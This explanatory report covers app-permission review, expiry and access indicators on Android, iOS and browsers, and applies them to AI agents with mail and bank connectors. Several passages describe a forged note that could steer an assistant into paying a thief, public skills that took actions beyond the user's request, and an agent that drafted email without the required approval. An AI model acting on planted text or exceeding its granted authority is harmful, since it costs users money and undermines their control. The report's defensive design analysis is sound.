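In January 2019, Google said it would start removing apps whose developers had not sent in the form. Developers who had sent it in had until March 9 to comply or win approval. A year later, Ahn (2020) reported in *How we fought bad apps and malicious developers in 2019* that the number of apps with access to text messages and call logs had fallen by 98%. By comparison, 59% of the apps that received the optional warnings Peddinti and colleagues studied dropped at least one permission. The two figures are not directly comparable because the warnings covered many kinds of permission, but the threat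 of removal from the store probably had the stronger effect.

The 98% figure measures access, not how many of those apps had misused messages or lost a feature that people relied on. Ahn also wrote that the remaining 2% of apps needed the data for their core function, but this only restates the reviewers' decisions.

### Refusals and reversals

Tasker lets people automate almost anything on an Android phone, such as sending a text when they leave work. Google refused its request for SMS and call log access. XDA Developers' *Google's restrictions on SMS/Call Log permissions* reproduces part of the refusal, in which Google said that caller ID and message syncing were allowed uses but "unnecessary for the core functionality" of Tasker. XDA Developers objected that Tasker's core function is to do whatever the user sets up, so any single action will look incidental.

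Tasker's developer, João Dias, published the refusal. Google then reversed its decision and added task automation to its list of exceptions, according to 9to5Google. But Wakdev, which makes NFC Tools and Droid Automation, applied under the new exception and reported only refusals. It removed functions such as sending a text message automatically and starting a task when a text arrived.

Cerberus, an app for finding lost or stolen phones, used text messages to send commands to a phone with no internet connection. Google turned it down, and a later version of the form explicitly ruled out this use of text messages. Android Police (2019) reported that the developers removed the text commands, along with alerts and call backups. Google's decision was consistent with its written rules, but Android Police also described smaller apps that were refused even though they fit the listed exceptions.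 By early January, a public complaint thread had more than 620 comments.

KDE Connect, which links a phone to a computer, also seemed to qualify for an exception, since the list included syncing messages between devices. Fella (2019), in *KDE Connect got removed from Google Play*, wrote that the project waited months for an answer, then received a refusal with no explanation and no chance to talk to a person. Google removed the app in March 2019, and the developers put up a version without text messaging. Linux Adictos reported that the developer of a similar app with the same permissions was surprised to find it still in the store. Within days, Google approved the full version of KDE Connect. According to OMG! Ubuntu, one problem was that the store listing did not explain the messaging feature well enough. If so, telling the developers about this fixable problem at the start could have prevented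 the removal.

The most serious loss may have been at Ugly Mugs, an app that warned sex workers in Ireland and the UK when a caller had a record of violence or other abuse. Google allowed apps to use the permissions for caller ID, but decided that this feature was unnecessary for Ugly Mugs or did not match the app's core functionality. Android Authority's *Google’s new permissions policy could cripple popular sex workers’ safety app* (2019) reported that hundreds of people used the app every day. Lucy Smyth, a director of the organization behind it, suspected that no human had read the application. Google said its teams carefully reviewed each submission. The refusal looked like a form letter, but a reviewer could have sent one after reading the application.

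Developers who tried to comply could still have their apps suspended. Titanium Backup's developers said they had removed the permissions, but the declaration form would not go away despite several attempts. Google then suspended the app, Android Police reported in February 2019.

These cases became public because the developers complained, so they can't show how often reviewers made mistakes. Tens of thousands of developers had updated their apps or submitted forms by mid-January, and most of them may have had no trouble. But apps with similar functions got different answers, and decisions were sometimes reversed after publicity. A developer with few users and no press contacts had less chance of getting a decision reconsidered.

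### Background location

Google made it harder in two ways for apps to get a phone's location while the user is doing something else. The first was through the permission prompt. Android 10 let users choose between allowing location access all the time and only while using the app (Solanki, Laxmi and Gaur, 2026, *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges*). Android 11 then removed "Allow all the time" from the prompt. Users who want that option have to select it on a settings page, according to Google's *Request background location*.

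The second obstacle was store review. Vitaldevara (2020) wrote in *Safer and More Transparent Access to User Location* that many apps requesting background location could have worked just as well with access only while they were visible. An app that sends emergency alerts or lets people share their location continuously with friends would have a strong case for background access, but an app that finds the nearest shop would not. Google planned to require approval for background access in new apps from August 2020 and in existing apps from November.

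Google's form for background location access asks the developer to describe one feature and explain why it cannot work without that access. The developer also supplies a short video showing the feature, the app's explanation to the user and the permission prompt. Google's *Understanding location in the background permissions* counts safety and health as significant benefits, while personalization, entertainment and convenience may count as minimal ones. Google does not allow access purely for advertising.

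When an app requests background location, Google's reviewer evaluates only the one feature the developer declares, but the approval covers the whole app. Google gives the example of a family app that alerts parents when a child leaves an area and also notifies users of nearby offers. It advises the developer to declare the child alert, because that is the more valuable feature. The offers might well have failed review on their own, but the app can use the same permission for them. The developer must tell users about every feature that uses background location, which leaves the decision about the offers to the user.

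The effect of the review is hard to measure. Vitaldevara reported that more than half of users had chosen "While app is in use" on Android 10, but that was before the review began. In April 2021, Google (2021) said it had started enforcing the policy and would publish figures on the permission's use in a later post. Google (2022) then reported that 98% of apps moving to Android 11 or higher had reduced their access to sensitive data and functions. That figure covers many kinds of access and several changes at once, and an app that gave up one minor permission could count the same as one that stopped tracking people at night.

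### Changes up to 2026

Google has continued to tighten both policies, usually when a narrower method becomes available. From January 27, 2027, it will no longer let apps read the call log to verify an account by phone call. Google tells developers to use the SMS Retriever or a digital credential instead.

A new button grants precise location for a single action, such as tagging a photo. Under the policy in Google's *Preview*, effective October 28, 2026, apps built for Android 17 or later must use the button if they need precise location only for one-time actions that the user starts. The declaration and review process now covers location access in general, including the button. Apps that want the whole address book must also explain why the contact picker is not enough.

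It is better to have working substitutes before restricting broad access. With file storage, Google restricted broad access before the substitutes worked for everyone. A working alternative also makes review easier, because the reviewer can point to it instead of having to decide whether a feature is "core".

### Review of access to Gmail

On the day it announced the text-message rules, Google announced a review of outside software that reads Gmail. This review matters more directly for agents, because an agent's Gmail connector uses the same OAuth scopes as any other outside program. Google classes the scopes for reading or changing a person's mail as "restricted" and puts the scope that only sends mail in a less strict category.

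Google limited the restricted scopes to certain kinds of software, such as email programs, backup services and tools that help people work with their mail. Developers may not use the mail for advertising, and their employees may read it only in narrow circumstances, such as with the user's consent. If the mail passes through the developer's servers, an outside assessor must regularly check the developer's security.

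Google initially estimated that developers would pay $15,000 to $75,000 or more for the assessment. The lower figure comes to 1.5 cents per user for a service with a million users, but $30 per user for one with 500, which could be more than each user pays for the product. Google later introduced a tiered system with cheaper assessments for many apps. It also exempted some software from the full process, including programs for personal use by a few people and programs that keep the mail on the user's device.

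The last exemption favors a safer design, since mail that never reaches the developer cannot leak from the developer's servers. Most AI assistants can't easily use it, because they send messages to a model on a remote server. For the assistant that pays the plumber, an assessor could check how the developer stores the invoice and who can see it. A good result would be only weak evidence about whether the model would act on a forged note in the same mailbox.

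### Google as reviewer and competitor

Google makes apps that compete with the ones it reviews. Bankhead wrote that the company applied the same criteria to all developers, including dozens of Google's own apps. The same criteria can still have unequal effects, because Google's calling and texting apps are the default on many phones, and a default app qualifies for access that a rival's add-on has to request as an exception.

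Some exceptions also favor established companies. An app that protects people from fraudulent text messages must already have a "track record of significant protection", shown by analyst reports, test results or similar evidence. This requirement makes sense because a thief could easily present an app that steals login codes as one that blocks scams. But a new security company can hardly build a record of checking text messages on Android if Google won't let its app read them.

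Careless review would explain many of these refusals, and none of them proves that Google meant to hurt competitors. Google had little obvious reason to suppress what Tasker and Cerberus offered. Nextcloud's case is more troubling because Google also sells file storage. Competition authorities have raised a similar conflict of interest over Apple's control of its phones.

Developers can avoid Google's review by distributing an app elsewhere. The version of KDE Connect on F-Droid kept its text-messaging features throughout. *Thwart Me If You Can*, a 2025 study of apps for secretly tracking a partner, found that Google's ban on such apps had pushed their developers to other stores and direct downloads. A stalker who has the victim's phone can install one, grant it constant location access and ignore the warnings. Store review does not prevent this, and neither does asking for consent, because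 the stalker, not the victim, taps "Allow."

Google could make the process fairer without loosening its strict rules. It could tell a refused developer which feature failed and which alternative would work, and have a second person decide the appeal. Unless the app is an immediate danger, Google could also leave the existing version in the store until the appeal is decided. KDE Connect and Titanium Backup would both have benefited from these changes.

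### Reviewing connectors and skills

Companies that make agents also run connector directories, and their reviews resemble Google's in some ways. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both required developers to describe each tool accurately and label whether it can only read data or can also change or delete it. Those labels help determine when an agent product asks the user for permission. A reviewer can test them by calling the tool and checking the result.

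The main-purpose test works fairly well for a connector with one job. If a connector finds invoices, its reviewer can ask why it requests permission to delete mail. The test works badly for a general assistant, for the same reason it worked badly for Tasker. Sending a text, reading a calendar and paying a plumber are all incidental to a product that is supposed to do whatever the user asks. A reviewer would therefore refuse or approve nearly everything, depending on how strictly they applied the test.

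Google has begun setting rules for agents on phones too. Its accessibility functions, designed to help people with disabilities, can let one app read the screen and press buttons in another. Google's policy bars their use by "an app that autonomously initiates, plans, and executes actions or decisions". Developers can instead give an assistant access to specific functions of their app through the AppFunctions interface. Google will require these functions to comply with all its store policies from April 14, 2027. Specific functions are easier to review than control of the whole screen. However, Google also makes an AI assistant, so its rules on how assistants may operate other apps affect its competitors.

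Skills are harder to review than connectors because a skill may consist largely of instructions that the model interprets. Some public skills in the SkillScope study took actions beyond the user's request. A reviewer who tested only the advertised function could miss an instruction that takes effect in a different task.

For the plumber's invoice, suppose a directory reviews a mail connector and a bank connector before the user installs them.

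| Question | What a reviewer can find out beforehand | What depends on the agent's later choices |
|---|---|---|
| What can each tool do? | Whether it can read, send, delete or pay, from its code or from tests | Which tool the agent uses, and for what |
| Where does the data go? | Which outside services the connector itself contacts | Whether the agent copies text from the mailbox into another tool |
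| Who gets paid? | Whether the bank limits payments to saved payees | Which saved payee, which invoice and how much |
| Can hostile text do damage? | How often a particular agent fell for a set of test messages | What the agent does with a message nobody tested |

Each connector could pass its own review and the two could still be dangerous together, because one brings in text from strangers and the other moves money. The directory's reviewer may not know which connectors a user will combine. Test results can also change when the company updates the model, even if neither connector changes.

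The 30-second video that Google requires from apps requesting background location is useful because an app's code will run much the same way on other phones. A video of an AI agent paying the right plumber shows only that one run succeeded. A reviewer could repeat the task hundreds of times with forged messages in the agent's mailbox and measure how often it pays a thief instead, but even a very low rate would still mean some thefts.

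Reviewers can do more by attaching limits that other software enforces. A directory could approve a bank connector only for payments to saved payees, up to a maximum the user sets, and the bank could refuse any other payment. The reviewer would have to check that the bank does refuse, which a test can settle.

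## Withdrawing access that is no longer used

An app that passes store review and gets the user's consent can keep its access long after the user stops opening it. Someone who let a parking app read their location on a trip may still have the app two years later, with the permission still in place. Anyone who buys the app or breaks into its developer's account then gets that access too. "Only this time" permissions expire almost at once, but most others last until someone withdraws them.

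### Why old grants accumulate

The average Android user installs more than 50 apps and leaves many of them unused for long periods, according to the Android Open Source Project. Prange, Knierim and colleagues studied 132 Android users and found that each had about 99 apps, with about 280 permissions granted across them (*I do (not) need that Feature!*, 2024).

Few people can keep track of that many. The researchers repeatedly asked participants whether a particular app on their phone currently had a certain permission. When it did, participants answered correctly 49% of the time, wrongly thought it didn't 21% of the time, and said they didn't know the other 30% of the time.

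Some people also don't know how to withdraw access. In *Stuck in the Permissions With You* (2023), 57.9% of one group of phone users said they had no idea how to remove a permission.

An app's access can even expand after the user has forgotten granting it. Android groups related permissions, and once a user has approved one, a later version of the app can get others in the same group without a prompt. *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk* (2026) examined 2.2 million Android apps with more than one version and found that 17% had gained permissions this way. This was somewhat more common among apps that virus scanners flagged as malware.

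Reminders can prompt users to review the permissions they have granted. The phone can also remove access automatically after a long period of disuse, on the assumption that the user no longer needs it.

### Android's automatic reset

In 2020, Android 11 began resetting an app's runtime permissions, such as location and contacts, if the user doesn't interact with the app for a few months. According to Google's *App hibernation*, this has the same effect as the user choosing "Deny" in the settings.

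In September 2021, Google announced that it would extend the reset to "billions more devices" running Android 6 or later, as The Record's *Google will extend Permission Auto-Reset feature to older Android versions* reported. The change began that December and worked through Google Play services, software that Google can update separately from the operating system. According to Google, the reset on these older phones happens after three months of disuse, and the user may receive a notification. The reset was on by default only for apps built for Android 11 or later. Users had to turn it on themselves for older apps, 9to5Google noted.

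Android 12 added hibernation. Besides losing its permissions, an unused app can no longer run background tasks or receive push notifications, even urgent ones, and Android deletes its temporary files. Android notifies the user which apps are hibernating and links to a settings page for opening or deleting them.

Opening the app ends hibernation but doesn't restore the app's permissions. The user has to grant them again, usually by answering a new prompt when a feature needs them.

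Android counts an app as used when someone opens it, taps one of its notifications or uses its widget (a small panel on the home screen), but not when they dismiss a notification. An app also stays active if other software uses it, so a password manager that fills in logins for other apps will not hibernate just because the user never opens it.

Some apps are exempt automatically, including apps in a work profile, apps that enforce an employer's rules on a phone, certain apps from mobile carriers, other app stores, and apps with no icon in the phone's app list.

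### Apps that work unattended

An app designed to run in the background may still be needed even if nobody opens it. Google's examples are apps that report family members' locations, sync data with a server, or communicate with a watch or television. A family safety app might go unopened on a child's phone for months while working as intended. If Android then removes its location permission, the notification appears on the child's phone, and the parent who relies on the app may not find out until the location stops updating.

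Developers of such apps can ask the user for an exemption:

1. The app checks whether the user has already turned hibernation off for it.
2. If not, it displays a screen explaining why it needs to keep working while unused.
3. It opens its own page in Android's settings.
4. The user turns off the switch, labeled "Pause app activity if unused" on Android 13 and later.

The app cannot flip the switch itself, but its developer writes the explanation, and a stalking app could claim to be a family safety app. The switch also exempts the app from both hibernation and permission expiry, so a user who flips it to keep an app syncing also stops that app's permissions from expiring.

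People can also need a rarely used app urgently. In billauer.co.il's *Android 12*, a user complained that when they needed a taxi after a car problem, they had to register with the taxi app again because Android had reset it after 90 days. Android is supposed to keep an app's main data and delete only temporary files, so the lost registration may have been partly the app's fault. Even so, the user would have to grant location access again before the app could find the car.

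### Unused site permissions in browsers

Websites also accumulate permissions, such as camera access granted for a single video call. Google's *New performance and safety features are coming to Chrome* announced that Chrome's Safety Check would revoke permissions from sites the user had not visited in a long time. The browser's source code, published by Chromium (2025), sets the period at 60 days. If the user restores a site's permissions through Safety Check, Chrome exempts that site from later removals.

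Mozilla is more cautious with Firefox, which by default waits 13 months before removing a site's unused permissions. As of April 2026, Mozilla had turned the feature on only in Nightly, a test version of the browser. Mozilla's *Unused Permission Expiry* explains that giving every permission a fixed lifetime would also affect sites that people use often, so Firefox removes permissions only from inactive sites.

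| System | Period of disuse | What resets the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Android | About three months | Opening the app, using its widget or notifications, or another app calling on it |
| Chrome | 60 days | Visiting the site |
| Firefox Nightly | 13 months | Clicking or typing on the site |

All three measure use of the app or site, not of the permission. A person who once gave a news site their location and reads the site every morning will never trigger a removal, even if only the site's weather page needs the location. The browser rules also cover only permissions held by websites, so they don't remove an extension's host permissions.

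Chrome has a different rule for notifications, because a site can send them whether or not the user ever returns. Agarwal's *Reducing notification overload for a quieter browsing experience in Chrome* reports that users interact with fewer than 1% of notifications. Chrome withdraws a site's permission to send them if the site sends many and the user rarely responds, which comes closer to measuring whether the user values the permission itself. In tests, Google found a "significant reduction" in notification overload and only a minimal change in total clicks, though Agarwal gives no figures for either.

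### What people revoke by hand

Prange and colleagues ran their study in April and May 2022. For two weeks, an app on participants' own phones checked every two hours whether any permission had changed and, if so, asked them why.

The study recorded 1,802 revocations, or nearly 14 per person. This is surprisingly high, since most participants said they used Android's permission manager less than once a month. Participants made fewer decisions than that, because one switch in Android's settings can control several of the permissions the researchers counted, such as reading and writing files. When an app's permissions changed, an average of four changed at once. The rate is also probably higher than among Android users in general, because the daily questions about permissions may have made participants more attentive than usual and most were young Europeans.

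Access to stored files made up 29% of the revocations, location 20%, the camera 11% and the microphone 8%. Participants mostly revoked permissions for apps they rarely used. When they restricted a popular app, they tended to remove access they could do without. For example, some revoked YouTube's and TikTok's access to the camera or microphone, which people need for making videos but not for watching them.

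Participants gave reasons for 682 revocations, and could give more than one for each. They said they didn't need the feature in 52% of cases, were concerned about privacy in 31%, and were concerned about the security of their phone in 13%. In 20%, they said they hadn't thought about it.

Automatic reset would miss many unused permissions, because it never removes camera access from a video app that someone watches every day. It is better at finding forgotten apps, which people are unlikely to think of when they open the settings.

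### The missing count of automatic resets

No one appears to have published a count of how many grants Android has reset or how many users restored them. Prange and colleagues come closest. Half of their participants had Android 11 or 12, and those phones recorded 808 revocations. Of these, 32 (4%) affected apps that the participant had not used during the study, so at most 32 could have been automatic resets. The study app skipped apps with no recorded use, so it may have missed some resets.

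Two weeks of data from 66 phones is too little to estimate how much access the reset removes over a year. The data also don't measure harm, such as how many safety apps stopped working.

Chrome records how many permissions it removes and how many days pass before a user restores them through Safety Check, and Firefox records removals by type. Publishing these figures would help designers choose between withdrawing unused access after 60 days and after 13 months. A low restoration rate would suggest that removals cause few problems but wouldn't prove it, since some users may not realize why a feature has stopped working.

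### Expiry by time, task or disuse

Agents can accumulate permissions in the same way if they keep them from one task to the next. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, warns that a permission granted for one purpose can spread to another unnoticed. Agents that handle one task at a time avoid this only because their permissions reset between tasks.

Suppose a user lets an assistant read mail and make a payment so it can pay the plumber. The table compares three ways to end that access.

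| Rule | When access ends | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Time | One hour after the grant | The assistant may finish in five minutes and keep access for another 55, or lose it while waiting for the bank |
| Task | When the bank confirms the payment | Software has to recognize reliably that the task is over |
| Disuse | 60 days after the last use | The assistant can still pay people for two months, and longer if it keeps using the access |

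*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes both problems with time limits. Shorter limits reduce leftover access but interrupt more tasks, and people who are constantly asked to renew access may choose a broad "remember my approval" option instead. The paper also suggests limiting how many times an agent can use a grant. For the plumber's invoice, permission to make one payment would be better than permission to make unlimited payments for an hour.

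Disuse is a weaker signal for agents than for phone apps, because an agent can create its own activity. An assistant that checks the mailbox every morning would keep its mail access indefinitely, even if the user had forgotten about it. A disuse rule for agents should therefore count only tasks the user has started or recently confirmed, and should track each permission separately, so that reading mail does not extend the agent's permission to make payments.

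*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) introduces Portico, a system that ends a coding agent's access when a task, or even part of a task, is finished. In one example, an agent has to add a time limit to one program file and carry the change into a second. It starts with access to the first file and its tests. When it needs the second file, it requests access, and Portico grants it under a rule written beforehand. Once the tests pass, Portico withdraws that access and rejects any attempt to use the old grant. The agent cannot regain access just by giving a reason.

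Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a system that granted the same access at the same times but never withdrew it. Both completed the test tasks equally well. Portico refused all 10 attempts to reuse access after it should have ended, while the other system allowed all 10. The refusals mainly confirm that the mechanism works as designed. The equal task success is more useful because it suggests that withdrawing access early need not interfere with the tasks, although the test was small and relied on an accurate written description of what each task needed.

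For the invoice, the bank's confirmation could serve the same purpose as the passing tests. The assistant's statement that it had finished would be less reliable, since a forged note could make it treat another payment as still due. Access for a task that never ends, such as sorting new mail every morning, would need a time limit or periodic renewal instead.

### How current agents end access

Claude Cowork's old sessions keep their folder permissions. The only permanent ways Michael and Roesner found to withdraw that access were changing the computer's own security settings, where available, or uninstalling the app. Automatically revoking a session's permissions after a few weeks of disuse would fix much of this without affecting current work.

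Other products have similar gaps. Michael and Roesner cite a survey of 18 web agents that found missing or deceptive options for revoking access. Of the research systems they reviewed, six clearly let users change or revoke permissions, but two of those allowed it only between sessions, so a user could not withdraw an agent's access during a long task.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that revoking access can block future reads but does not remove information the agent has already stored. If the user disconnects the mailbox, the assistant may still have the doctor's letter in a saved session. Revocation also doesn't cancel a payment request the assistant has already sent, so the user would have to ask the bank to stop it.

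If the bank's reply gets lost, the assistant may not know whether it has paid the plumber, and retrying could pay him twice. The paper recommends giving every attempt at the same operation the same identifier so the bank can recognize a repeat. Revoking access would prevent the second attempt but would not show whether the first one succeeded.

When a user grants an OAuth scope, the software receives an account token that can remain valid after the user loses interest in the product. According to the *Security Update* from Context, an AI company, attackers who broke into the company probably stole tokens belonging to some users of its AI Office Suite, a consumer product it has since shut down. The attackers appear to have used one of these tokens to enter the Google Workspace of Vercel, a web hosting company. Vercel was not a customer of Context, but at least one Vercel employee had apparently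 signed up for the suite with a work account and chosen "Allow All".

If the employee had stopped using the product months earlier, a rule that makes unused tokens expire could have made the stolen token useless. The account provider, here Google, is best placed to enforce this rule because it can reject a token even after someone has copied it from another company's servers. A company that closes an AI product should also revoke its users' tokens before it shuts down the servers, since former users have little reason to remember connecting an account.

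## Showing users what was accessed

People can withdraw access only if they know an app has it. When Prange and colleagues asked Android users about permissions their apps held, the users recognized them only about half the time. Phones therefore also show when an app uses a sensitive permission. These displays can reveal a use that the user didn't have in mind when answering the original prompt, but they don't block it.

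### What phones record

| Display | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone indicators (iOS 14) | An orange dot when an app uses the microphone, or a green one for the camera | Whether the microphone is on as well when the dot is green |
| Android indicators (Android 12) | An icon when an app uses the microphone or camera | The app's name, until the user opens a menu and taps the icon |
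| Android's privacy dashboard (Android 12) | Which apps used location, camera and microphone, and when | When apps read contacts, calendars or call logs |
| Apple's App Privacy Report (iOS 15.2) | When apps used sensitive data in the past seven days, and which internet domains they contacted | Which data went to which domain |
| Background-location reminders | That an app has been using location while the user was doing something else | Where the app sent the location |

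The indicators show only that an app has access at that moment. 9to5Mac explains that when the green dot is on, iOS can't detect whether the app is recording the camera feed or what it does with the feed. A video call and a secret recording therefore look the same to the user. In 2026, Google announced a similar indicator for location in Android 17. According to Google's *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026), tapping it opens a list of the apps that recently used location and lets the user change those apps' permissions. Help Net Security's *Android 17 tweaks location privacy with one-time access* reports that the indicator appears only for non-system apps.

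Android's dashboard keeps a history of access that people can check later. When Google announced the dashboard in May 2021, its timeline covered the past 24 hours, according to the Android Developers Blog. The test version had no timeline for contacts, call logs or the calendar. Google told Android Authority that a timeline would be less useful for data that changes infrequently, such as call logs. That is a weak reason to leave it out, because an app can copy an address book by reading it once.

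Developers can add an explanation to the dashboard. Android Developers' *Explain access to more sensitive information* describes an icon beside the app's name that opens a screen the developer has written. These explanations may be false, like the reasons in permission prompts, and Android's timeline shows only that the access happened.

Apple's report covers more, but it is off by default. According to Apple's *About App Privacy Report*, the phone starts collecting information only after the user turns the report on, so someone who turns it on because they suspect an app cannot see what the app did before then. The phone encrypts the records and does not send them to Apple.

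Apple's *Inspecting app activity data* describes the entries behind the report. An access entry records the app, the kind of data, and when the access began or ended. A network entry records the app, the domain, the times of the first and latest connections, and the number of connections in seven days. Nothing links the two kinds of entry. A user could learn that a payment app read the contacts at 3:46 p.m. and connected to an advertising company's domain ten times that week, but not which contacts it read or whether it sent any of them to that domain.

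None of these displays shows access that bypasses the permission system. Reardon and colleagues (2019) found Android apps that obtained protected data this way.

### Whether people notice the indicators

*An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Privacy Indicators* (Guerra, Scalabrino and colleagues, 2023) tested whether Android's indicators make people aware of camera and microphone use. In the study, 122 Android users completed four tasks on a simulated phone that ran in their own phone's browser. In two tasks, the camera or microphone had an obvious purpose, such as taking a picture to send in WhatsApp. In the other two, the simulated app used it for no visible reason, such as turning on the camera while the participant posted a tweet. Each person saw the indicator in two of the four tasks. After each task, the researchers asked whether the app had used the camera or microphone, and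 when.

The results below exclude two people who reported hidden use when there was nothing on the screen to reveal it.

| Use of the camera or microphone | Noticed with the indicator | Noticed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 100 of 120 (83.3%) | 93 of 120 (77.5%) |
| Hidden | 6 of 120 (5%) | 0 of 120 |

The indicator made little difference when people could already see a camera preview or a call screen. When the indicator was the only sign of access, 95% of people missed it.

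These participants were better prepared than most phone users to notice the indicators. They had just completed a tutorial that covered them, and by the last task the researchers had already asked three times about camera and microphone use. Yet only 2 of the 57 people who saw the indicator in that task noticed the hidden microphone use. Experience didn't help much either. Of the 33 participants who already used Android 12 or later, 4 noticed hidden use.

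Distraction explains only part of this. Afterwards, the researchers showed participants still images of the screens, including one with the indicator. Of the 114 people who had missed the hidden use, only 10 picked the right image. Some may have kept their first answer to move on, but others probably did not see the small icon or know what it meant.

In *Visual Attention and Privacy Indicators in Android*, Guerra, Milanese and colleagues tracked the eyes of 29 university students as they played games and answered quizzes on a phone. Android's privacy indicator appeared for eight seconds at a time. Students looked at or near it for an average of about one second during a quiz and not at all during a game. They looked at a larger, pulsing disk for about two seconds in the quiz and 0.2 seconds in the game. Eye tracking on a phone is imprecise, and the researchers discarded 40 of their 174 observations.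 Still, the study suggests that an app could avoid detection by using the microphone while the user is playing a game.

Guerra and colleagues also tried a much more prominent notice in their 2023 study. For five seconds, a banner showed the app's name and what it was using, while a red icon and moving red bands down the sides of the screen drew attention to it. Thirty-eight people, some of whom had taken part in the first experiment, compared it with Android's indicator. They noticed hidden use in 27 of 38 cases with the banner and in 4 of 38 with the indicator.

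The banner worked well in a short experiment where each person saw it twice. If a phone showed it for every voice message and video call, people would probably learn to ignore it, as they ignore repeated prompts. It would make more sense to show the banner only in unusual cases, such as when an app uses the microphone for the first time in months or while the screen is off.

### Getting people to act on what they see

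An early Android tool suggests that a general warning often isn't enough. In *PermissionWatcher*, Struse, Seifert and colleagues built a home-screen display with a face that looked worried if any installed app had a risky combination of permissions, such as access to both contacts and the internet. More than 1,000 people used it. The tool found suspicious apps on 98.7% of their phones, but only about 9% of users deleted any through it. In a separate survey of 113 people, 44% had said they would delete an app after such a warning.

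People may have removed some apps in other ways, so 9% is a minimum. The warning was also weak because it described what apps could do with their permissions, not what they had done, and it appeared on almost everyone's phone.

Daily messages about how apps actually used data had a stronger effect. In *Your Location Has Been Shared 5,398 Times!* (2015), Almuhimedi, Schaub and colleagues studied 23 Android users in three stages of about a week each. They first only recorded what the apps did, then gave participants a permission manager, a screen for viewing and changing each app's permissions. In the last stage, participants also received a daily message about how often apps had used one kind of data, such as location.

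With only the permission manager, 22 of the 23 participants reviewed their permissions at least once. Together they reviewed them 51 times and restricted 272 permissions, but they mostly stopped after the first few days. Once the messages began, participants reviewed their permissions another 69 times and restricted 122 more. The messages led 95% of participants to reassess their permissions and 58% to restrict some further.

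No group went through the last stage without messages, so something else could have caused the second round of changes. But participants had largely stopped making changes before the messages began, so the messages are the most likely cause. The study was too short to show whether people would still respond after receiving many messages.

### How exposure changes apps

Showing what an app accessed can protect even users who never look, if someone else notices and the developer responds. In June 2020, test versions of iOS 14 began showing a notice when an app read text that the user had copied from another app. People posted videos of TikTok triggering the notice repeatedly as they typed. TikTok said the reads were part of a feature for detecting spam, and it removed the feature. After a user exposed similar reads by LinkedIn, the company also promised to stop them.

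This depended on a few attentive people and bad publicity, so it may not work for an app with a small audience. The notices could not show whether either company had stored or misused the copied text.

Displays also give honest developers a reason to check their own apps. Before the dashboard appeared, Google advised developers to review how their apps accessed data, including through code from other companies. Android 11 had introduced a tool that shows which part of an app is responsible for each access. Apple gives similar advice, because a component from another company can make connections that the app's developer doesn't know about.

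### What an agent's record should contain

An agent's activity record can be more informative than Apple's report. The phone records data access and network connections separately, but an agent's runtime handles both the result of a mail search and the details of the payment that follows, so it can put them in one entry.

A useful entry states what data the agent read, where the data went, what the agent did, and what authority it relied on, meaning the permission or approval that allowed the action. Suppose the assistant has found the plumber's invoice and paid it. The entry might look like this:

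| Part of the entry | Sample | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "Pay the plumber's invoice," typed by the user at 10:14 | The agent's runtime |
| Data read | Three messages matching "plumber invoice", and one attachment | The mail service |
| Destination | Messages and attachment to the AI company's server; amount and account number to the bank | The agent's runtime |
| Action | Paid $180 at 10:16 to the plumber's saved account | The bank |
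| Authority | Permission to read mail, granted March 3; this payment approved by the user at 10:16 | The mail service and the bank |

The model should not write the entry, because if it mistook the forged note for a real one, it might honestly report that it had paid the plumber. The bank would instead report a payment to an account the user had never paid before. The runtime could add that the account number matched one in a message that arrived on Monday, showing the user where the mistake began.

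The authority line would also expose assumptions about consent. When Claude created an email draft without the required approval, an entry reading "no approval recorded" would have let Michael and Roesner see the problem without asking.

The destination line needs to include the company that runs the model. Most assistants send the invoice's text to a remote server, though users may think of it as going straight from their mailbox to their bank.

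Some actions would still be hard to record. A coding agent's log may contain the command "python3 setup.py" but not which files the program read or where it sent them. To record those details, software outside the agent would have to monitor the program as it ran, as Caper does when it tests commands in an isolated workspace.

### Why a full log is too long

Wijesekera and colleagues counted roughly 5,100 sensitive requests per phone user per day. Reading one day's log at two seconds per line would take nearly three hours. An agent's log could also grow quickly, since one errand may involve several searches, a dozen opened messages and retries after errors.

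Grouping the agent's steps by task would help. The user could see one line, "Paid the plumber $180, approved by you; read three messages", and open the full entry if something looked wrong. The complete log would remain available for investigating a theft or a software fault.

A short summary of what an assistant did can leave out the one step that mattered, so fixed rules should determine what it must include. The summary should always list payments, deletions, messages to other people and data sent to a new destination. If the assistant opened a doctor's letter while searching for an invoice, the summary should mention that too, because the user would not expect it.

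The log can itself be a privacy risk. If it contained the text of every message the agent read, anyone who obtained the log could read much of the mailbox. A link to each message would usually be enough, and the mail service could still check the user's identity before showing the message.

Even a perfect log entry appears only after the payment. It could help the user call the bank quickly or stop a second payment, but it cannot replace prior approval for an action that nobody can undo.

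### What Android shows about agents

Google has started to build displays for agents on Android. Android Authority's *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision* (2026) describes a page called "Agents" in an August 2026 test version of Android 17. The page is meant to list agents that can access information or act within apps, apparently including those from other companies. It was still empty when Android Authority tried it. A list like this would help people find an agent they had forgotten, but it wouldn't show what the agent had done.

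Google has also announced Android Halo, an indicator that appears while an agent is working in the background. According to *Google shares more details about Android Halo and how it'll work* (Sharma, 2026), agents will be able to use this spot in the status bar to report progress, ask questions and deliver results. The user would then see facts that Android can establish, such as that an agent is running, in the same place as progress messages such as "Invoice paid", which may be only the agent's own account. Android could make the difference clear by labeling which facts it or the bank has confirmed.

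Neither feature provides a history of an agent's actions. Google has promised a new version of the privacy dashboard that tracks AI activity, but had not released it by the end of August. Android had begun logging data that leaves Private Compute Core, a protected part of the system where AI features process personal data on the phone. That log could help fill in the destination line of an entry. But if an agent works mainly on a remote server, the company running the server would have to supply much of the rest of the entry.

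## Measuring what restriction costs in usefulness

A user who switches off a game's access to their location may worry that the game will stop working. Researchers have tested whether this happens by withholding data from phone apps. Most apps kept running, and in the most careful experiment about half lost nothing a user would notice. A minority could no longer perform their main function.

Refusing access can cause four kinds of problems. Suppose a user refuses to give a payment app access to their contacts. The app may lose a function, such as finding friends who also use it. Another function may still work but less well, so that the user has to type in a plumber's phone number. If the app keeps asking for access, the user spends time answering prompts. The developer also has to make the app work without the contacts.

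### Giving apps false data

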